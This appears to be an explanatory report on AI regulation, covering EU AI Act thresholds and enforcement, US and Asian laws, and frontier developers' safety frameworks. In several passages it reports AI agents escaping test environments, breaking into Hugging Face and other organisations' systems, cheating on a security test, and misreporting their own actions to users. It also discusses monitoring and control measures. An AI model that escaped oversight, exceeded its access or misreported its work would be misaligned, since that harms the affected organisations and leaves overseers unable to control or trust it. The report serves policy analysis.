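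Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation, as long as they publish the parameters and don't make money from the model. They must still produce the copyright policy and the summary. An office that downloads such a model may therefore get only the documentation that the model's developers chose to publish. The exemption doesn't apply if the model carries systemic risk, which in EU law means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

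### Who counts as having systemic risk?

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most capable group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For the kind of language model in common use, a developer can estimate the number before training starts:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with one billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^22 operations, just under the threshold for a general-purpose model. Trained on the same text, a model would need about 110 billion parameters to reach the threshold for systemic risk.

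A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches that threshold or it learns that the model will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than expected at that level, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

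The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. One weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 5.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The measure also excludes gains made after training, such as better scaffolding. And it can cover a large model that is now far behind the frontier.

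Unlike an ability test, the computation threshold can be applied before a model exists, because the developer already knows how much computation it plans to use. The figure is also hard to dispute. The threshold is therefore a decent way to decide whom to question first, but a poor way to decide which models are safe. An institution shouldn't infer what a model can't do from the fact that it falls below the threshold.

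### How the Code of Practice handles risks nobody listed

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft and misuse.

These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can follow the Code to show compliance, or persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while Meta has not signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only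 the chapter on safety and security.

The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; attacks on computer systems; and harmful manipulation of people. The Code also requires signatories to search for other risks. Without that duty, it would have the same weakness as the benefits office's list of tested risks.

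1. The provider lists other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to take account of incidents and near misses, of what it learns from watching the model in use, and of what others have found in similar models.
2. It looks at the nature and sources of each risk, such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and decides which ones are systemic.
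3. It writes scenarios for those risks and tests the model against them. The testing should include open-ended work meant to turn up unexpected behaviour, and the testers should try about as hard to draw out an ability as a determined misuser would.
4. It keeps watching after release. If the model's abilities change materially, for example because it gets new tools or more computation at the time of use, the provider has to revisit its assessment. For its most capable models, it must normally update its report to the AI Office at least every six months.

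The Hugging Face incident shows how this could work. After METR published its findings in August, no signatory could reasonably leave collusion between agents out of its next assessment. Every company then has to look for a risk that surprised one of them, but only after the first incident has happened.

The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports. A provider must make a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

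The main weakness is that the provider both searches for risks and decides which ones count as systemic. A hidden ability to guess illnesses might affect millions of people if enough institutions used the same model, or it might look like a small privacy problem that each customer should handle. The provider decides first, and it has a commercial reason to prefer the second answer. In November 2026, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a similar complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their view that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check.

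### When does fine-tuning make an institution a provider?

Many institutions adapt a model to their own work. A benefits office might fine-tune one on old letters so that the model's drafts follow the house style. If that made the office the provider of a new general-purpose model, it would have to write documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary for a model whose original training it knows almost nothing about.

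The Commission's guidelines set the line at one-third of the computation used to train the original model. Suppose the supplier trained a model of 560 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^25 operations. The line is then about 1.7 × 10^25. The office fine-tunes it on a million letters of 300 tokens each, or 300 million tokens:

6 × (5.6 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 10^21 operations

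That is about 1/17,000 of the threshold. If the office trains the whole model, the parameter count is the same for both the office and the supplier, so only the amount of text matters. To reach the threshold, the office would have to train on a third as much text as the supplier did. That is 5 trillion tokens, or about 17 billion letters.

Suppliers don't always publish their training computation. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the office can't find out or estimate the figure, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. In this example the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24, more than three thousand times the computation used in the office's fine-tune. For a small model without systemic risk, it would be only 3.3 × 10^22, so a university that retrains one heavily should calculate the computation involved before assuming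 that it falls below the threshold.

If an organisation crosses the threshold, its duties are limited to the modification, and it must document what it changed and what new data it used. But an organisation that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all of the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

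The line applies only to parties other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's summary, notes that further training by the original provider, whatever its size, stays within the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. So the supplier can change the benefits office's assistant considerably and legally still be providing the same model. It has to update its documentation, but the law sets no point at which it must close the old record and start a new one.

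The one-third rule spares hospitals and ministries a great deal of paperwork, as intended. But it measures the computing power used to modify a model, and a small amount can have a large effect. Somebody could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model using a tiny fraction of the threshold and have no obligations under this chapter of the Act. The guidelines are also not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU could eventually set a different threshold.

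### What the benefits office still owes

An office far below the threshold still has duties as the deployer of its assistant and, if it built the assistant, as the provider of that system.

Some requirements already apply. Since 2 August 2026, a system that talks to people must make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Generated text, sound and images must carry marks that software can detect, although Soares reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add them. Bans on certain practices, such as emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025.

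The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk uses, which it again identifies by intended purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, uses applications for public benefits to illustrate why rules are needed, since people may be unable to find out whether an AI system treated them unfairly. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks, and its recitals mention software that sorts incoming documents into categories. The old tool would probably have qualified for this exception, so long as it didn't profile the claimants.

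The new assistant is harder to classify. Sorting claims may be exempt, but helping caseworkers assess them probably isn't. Suppose the office bought it as a general assistant for drafting and summarising, and caseworkers then started asking it who qualifies for housing support. An organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't changed a single parameter. The office's legal position could therefore change substantially because of how staff use the assistant, even though fine-tuning it on a million letters would barely affect that position.

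But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments delayed these duties until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. From 2 December 2027, a public body will also have to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before deploying it, and update the assessment if relevant facts change. The Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and asked for comments by 15 January 2027.

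Until then, the Act's current rules for general-purpose models bind the supplier much more than the office. A claimant who thinks the assistant judged her unfairly has to rely mainly on data protection, equality and administrative law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year that providers had these duties, the Commission couldn't punish breaches. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand information, get access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

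The European Commission says it prefers technical talks with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. It has few staff for this work. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 people in July, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

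According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their paperwork ready.

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests came in two groups. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that had published no detailed training summary and hadn't joined the informal talks. A year after the duty to publish a summary began, dozens of providers had apparently not met it, even though it is one of the simplest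 requirements in the Act. Institutions therefore have reason not to assume that their suppliers have complied.

The Commission then faced a harder case after that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations, in both cases during tests. In October, the Commission asked both companies for information. It sent further questions on 6 November, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon. She said that the companies' incident reports did not give a full picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and wanted to know how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were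 doing.

As this last remark shows, incident reporting is limited because a provider can report only what it notices, and nobody has set up a monitor for an ability that nobody planned. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether it applies. The legal definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and the agents were being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market.

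The text gives the Commission some support. Providers have to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if nothing before release ever counted. The argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale when it misbehaved in a test. It is much weaker for a model that was never released, because the definition seems to exclude such models. If courts agree with the lawyers, a developer's most capable model could stay outside these rules for as long as the developer keeps it in the laboratory, when its abilities are least known.

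KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026) reports that both companies had replied by 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. As of 4 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings over the incidents and no fine under these rules.

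### A complaint channel for those who build on models

The benefits office can alert the European Commission to a problem itself. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how an organisation that has built a system on someone else's model can report the model's provider.

Suppose the office's supplier releases a new version and doesn't update its documentation for three months. To complain, the office fills in a form, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, and describes the suspected breach in enough detail for the Commission to assess it. It should attach evidence where it can, such as the old document and dated examples of the new behaviour. The office has to identify itself, but the Commission promises to treat the complaint as confidential.

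A complaint doesn't decide anything by itself, but a good one could give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry, as Mondaq's analysis notes. It won't get the office using the model compensation or a corrected model by next week. That office may also hesitate to complain about the only supplier it has tested, because a supplier asked about a late document could probably work out who complained. A group of public bodies complaining together would have less to fear.

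The channel covers only the model provider's duties under the Act. If the supplier documents its model properly but the model still writes bad letters, the office has to address the quality problem through its contract.

### Laws outside the EU

California's and New York's laws are narrower than the EU's. Both deal with catastrophic risk from the very largest developers, and neither offers much to organisations that build on those developers' models. South Korea's law is closer to the EU's, while China regulates what the public can see.

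| Law | Who is covered | What triggers the main duties | Does it reach abilities nobody foresaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers that place a model on the EU market | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes, if the risk is large enough. The Code requires a search beyond its list |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | More than 10^26 operations | Partly. Developers must assess catastrophic risks, but the law defines these as foreseeable and limits them to certain kinds |
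| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, on much the same definition | More than 10^26 operations | Partly, in much the same way as California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | AI businesses whose systems affect the Korean market | At least 10^26 operations, along with tests of how advanced and risky the system is | In principle. Risk management covers the whole lifecycle, without a closed list of risks |
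| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (in force since August 2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Offering the service to the public, with a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion | Only once an ability shows up in content. Providers must remove unlawful output and correct the model |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human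 oversight, or escaping human control.

Much depends here on which risks count as "foreseeable." A developer that had never imagined hundreds of agents pooling their efforts could say that the risk wasn't foreseeable in June 2026, but it could hardly say so in September, after METR had described it happening.

California's incident-reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, but the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this covers agents that cheated on a security test and then left the test environment. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in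 imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours, which is stricter for most incidents.

Neither state's law would apply to a benefits office that fine-tunes a model, because both cover only developers that reach 10^26 operations with their own computation. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so California's law doesn't cover some models that are subject to the full set of EU duties.

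The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. California can impose up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeated ones. South Korea's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. For a company with billions in revenue, only the EU's percentage-based fine, which the EU hasn't yet imposed, is large enough to affect whether it releases a model.

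China's measures come closest to the promise "we control what it says", because they make the provider responsible for content regardless of which of the model's abilities produced it. They don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. They would cover an assistant that answers claimants' questions on a website, but not the same assistant if only caseworkers used it.

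### The Berkeley profile

An institution can also adopt a voluntary standard. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, publishes a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI and foundation models. It adapts the general AI framework of the US standards agency, NIST, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The profile is mainly for developers of large models, but it also has guidance for those who build on them.

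Two of the profile's recommendations are useful where the laws are weak. It asks organisations to keep track of important risks even when they can't yet measure them. The benefits office has no error rate for the assistant's guesses about illness, so a system that counts only measured risks would leave those guesses out of the record. Under the profile, the office keeps them on the list, notes that nobody has measured them, and has to review them before it next decides whether to expand or continue the service.

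The profile also suggests that each organisation in the chain should take on the tasks for which it has the information and ability to act, particularly if it has much more of these than the others. The supplier would test for dangerous abilities and try to discover unexpected ones by having people probe the model at length. The office would test what happens when the model handles real claims. This division is close to the compromise EU lawmakers reached after two years of argument, but the office can adopt it now, without waiting for December 2027.

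No regulator checks whether an organisation that cites the profile has followed it. A public body can make some of its steps binding by writing them into a tender. For example, the tender can require a list of known but unmeasured risks, updated with every new version. A supplier that signs the contract must deliver the list, and the public body can check whether it has changed.

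## Have the developers' own commitments held as capabilities grew?

The benefits office's supplier has probably made promises about dangerous abilities too. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework that sets out which abilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first versions in 2023, before any law required them to. Unlike the office, they expected their models to keep gaining abilities, so their commitments had a better chance of lasting.

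### How a safety framework works

A developer first names the kinds of severe harm it is worried about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For each category, the developer sets a capability threshold, which describes the abilities that would make a model count as dangerous. It then tests new models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before taking the next step, such as releasing the model or continuing to train it.

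OpenAI's main thresholds are High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at Critical for the first time on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

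A developer that acts only when a test shows the threshold has been passed will act too late. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and tests for this every three months. At AISI's February 2026 rate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task a model can complete would grow by a factor of 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.56, between tests. The developer therefore has to act when a model can complete tasks of about 26 hours (40 ÷ 1.56). Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels for this reason. But capabilities grew faster than AISI's trend with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so even this margin might have been too small.

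Testing also can't show whether the safeguards are good enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complained that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because a filter that stops 90 percent of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.99 percent both count as safeguards, and a customer needs to know which the company has promised.

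### How developers add a new kind of risk

OpenAI's original framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, set up a workstream to find new categories of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns". The April 2025 version has stricter conditions for adding a category. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Risks that OpenAI doesn't understand well enough or can't yet test properly go into "Research Categories". These include models that copy themselves, deliberately do badly on tests, or get around safety mechanisms.

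Requiring that a danger be measurable is reasonable, since nobody can apply a threshold without a test, but there is often no test for an ability that nobody planned. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, getting around safety mechanisms had been a Research Category for fifteen months. OpenAI had thought of the risk but had set no threshold for it that would trigger safeguards, although it did have thresholds for the agents' hacking skills.

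Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum capability the model would need to do so. It calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level. In September 2025 it used this approach to add harmful manipulation. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked risks, choosing to address it through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Both companies followed their own procedures but reached nearly opposite conclusions about much the same capability.

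Anthropic's current policy relies on Risk Reports, regular public assessments of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic can therefore discuss a new danger in its next report without first defining a threshold. That is faster, but describing a danger doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

Regulators can also push a company to add a category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document about the company's legal duties, has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither is a Tracked Category, but both are among the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must examine. OpenAI probably covered them because of the Code rather than because they met its own five conditions.

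### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. This was the most demanding promise in any of these documents. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic now expects to hold back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

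One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped when it wrote the first version, and that some of the security measures for the most dangerous models were beyond what a single company could achieve. Its main argument was that if careful developers stop and others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

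Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that the change was understandable but was more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competition has some force. If it leads its nearest rival by three months and the missing safeguards would take five, then pausing would put the rival ahead for two months. If the rival is less careful, the pause could make the world more dangerous. But if every developer adopted the same rule, all but the leader would be free to continue, and if the top companies were close together, nobody would pause. Each company also estimates its own lead, and it has a strong financial reason to conclude that the lead is too small to require a pause.

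The new rule is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic and fifteen other companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, with no exception for a company that is behind its rivals.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, and that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI said it was not simply reacting to the Hugging Face incident.

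*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the changes OpenAI had already made. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that samples every token a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which increases the computation needed by about 20 percent. If all of that becomes extra time, a 60-day training run will take 72 days, while a competitor without monitoring can still finish in 60.

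OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Developers choose safeguards according to how capable they think a model is, so they provide too little protection against abilities they did not expect.

The next test came on 20 September, when a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is useful but won't help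 if people take two hours to decide whether to give the order.

A week later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. If the model had been released, the benefits office might have received a letter-writing assistant that incorrectly reported checking a deadline.

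The decision is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the framework works. None of the faults belongs to a Tracked Category, so the thresholds alone would probably not have stopped the release. The company also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold back a model that ignored instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the cancellation as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. A better test would be a model that customers loved but that failed a safety threshold.

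OpenAI did release models that reached Critical. GPT-6 Astra came out in September with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI also gave a few approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security holes and showing how attackers could use them. These releases don't necessarily break the promise, because the April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development at Critical only until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did pause some work on Astra while it strengthened its safeguards, but it decided what was adequate after it had a model it wanted to sell.

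On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for the new practices.

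By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to escape, and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. These measures go well beyond what it was doing in July.

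But the post did not replace the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, more than three months after announcing it, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force. Until it does, outsiders can't tell which of the new practices OpenAI has promised to keep and which it could quietly drop next year.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI applies the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

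### What the scorecards measure

Several studies have tried to score companies on their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, covers sixteen companies that made eight promises to the Biden administration, beginning in July 2023. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide for each promise and searched for public evidence that each company had kept it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

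Companies scored worst on protecting model parameters from theft. The average was 17 percent, and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent (0.17 × 16 ÷ 5). But the study could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that guards its parameters well without saying so would score zero, and it may have a good security reason for not disclosing.

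*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. The scores, based on 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Nearly all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, didn't specify which capabilities would make the company pause, and had no systematic way to look for unknown risks.

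These low scores partly reflect the high standard. No company has much experience putting numbers on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a company could earn points with a made-up number without making anyone safer. The study also scored what companies wrote, so a company could get a good score for a framework it ignored. Both studies came out before Anthropic dropped its pledge and before OpenAI's agents escaped.

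*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared the developers' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including the EU's AI Act, the US medical device regulator and nuclear inspections. It rated each on six questions, such as whether outsiders can hold anyone to account and whether the people affected can challenge decisions, using a four-step scale from "strong" to "failing". Five of the 36 ratings were "failing", and four of those went to the voluntary commitments.

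To rate the voluntary commitments on accountability, for example, Rost asked whether an outside body could observe a company's conduct, require it to justify itself and impose consequences. He found that the commitments met none of these conditions. Companies chose what to disclose, answered to no independent forum, and could revise their promises without anyone else's agreement.

Rost acknowledges that he invented the framework and did all the rating himself, and that another analyst might disagree on borderline cases. The comparison also can't show why the voluntary commitments did so badly. Perhaps frontier models are too capable for people to oversee, or perhaps any voluntary scheme would be weak, whatever technology it covered. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it is more hopeful, because lawmakers can make a scheme compulsory.

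### Did the companies bend or learn?

This record may mean that the commitments failed whenever they became burdensome. More generously, it may mean that the companies knew very little when they wrote their first frameworks and corrected them as they learned more. That would be less worrying than if they had learned nothing between 2023 and 2026.

When a developer changes its commitments, the timing of the change, whether it made the rules looser or stricter, and who had to agree are more informative than the developer's stated reasons. Those reasons can't settle whether the commitments held, because a company under commercial pressure will usually have a good argument for relaxing a rule.

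| Change | When it came | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones (April 2025) | Three months before OpenAI first treated a model as High | Looser, with conditions |
| Anthropic narrows the insiders its security standard must guard against (May 2025) | About a week before it released the first model that needed the standard | Looser |
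| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 2026) | When it was struggling to show that new models were below the next threshold | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| OpenAI adds monitoring, pauses and safety reviews (August to November 2026) | After its agents escaped and as Astra reached Critical | Stricter in practice, but not yet in a published framework |

Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard looks the most like bending a commitment. The original standard may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic had known about it for a long time and relaxed it just before it would have applied. Its explanation would have been much easier to believe if it had made the change a year earlier.

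The change in February 2026 reflected both what Anthropic had learned about testing and competitive pressure. Anthropic had learned that tests couldn't reliably place a model above or below a threshold, and regular Risk Reports are a sensible response. But uncertainty about a threshold is also a reason for more caution, and it doesn't explain why the promise should depend on a rival's progress. Anthropic itself attributed that condition to competition.

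OpenAI's changes look more like learning, because they made the rules stricter and took time and computation to carry out. They also weaken the claim that no company can pause alone, since OpenAI did so twice while its rivals carried on. Both pauses were short, though, and followed a scandal that had drawn regulators' attention. OpenAI might not have paused in response to a private warning from one of its researchers.

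None of the four cases required agreement from anyone outside the company. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required its board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint board members. That is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but the board still has a duty to the company. OpenAI says that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions either group sees.

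### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ a good deal:

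| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information from the reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Only that run at first. The scope of a broader study of monitoring is not yet settled |
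| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't ask for a deletion simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a deletion affects its conclusions. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies. Both are serious organisations and could well find problems that OpenAI has missed.

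But the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what an outsider most needs to know. Three former OpenAI safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Their dispute with OpenAI over sharing information with outsiders gives them a reason to be critical, but also direct knowledge of how such projects work.

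### The White House accord, certificates and courts

OpenAI says the evaluations also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls on each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump described it as morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

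The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by letting an auditor see things that a company doesn't publish. A study like the one by Wang and colleagues would no longer have to score every undisclosed security measure as zero. But an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and a company that writes its own can pass by promising little.

A shared standard would help, and thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write one by early 2027. OpenAI has also said it will push for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. The companies know the technology better than anyone else, but they would be writing rules for themselves.

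Private certification is another possibility. A company can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as Anthropic did in January 2025. An approved auditor checks that the company has procedures for finding and handling risks. The benefits office can learn from the certificate that its supplier is reasonably well organised, but not what the supplier's newest model can do. In 2025, California's legislators considered going further with a bill under which private bodies would certify developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. Developers would have a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier.

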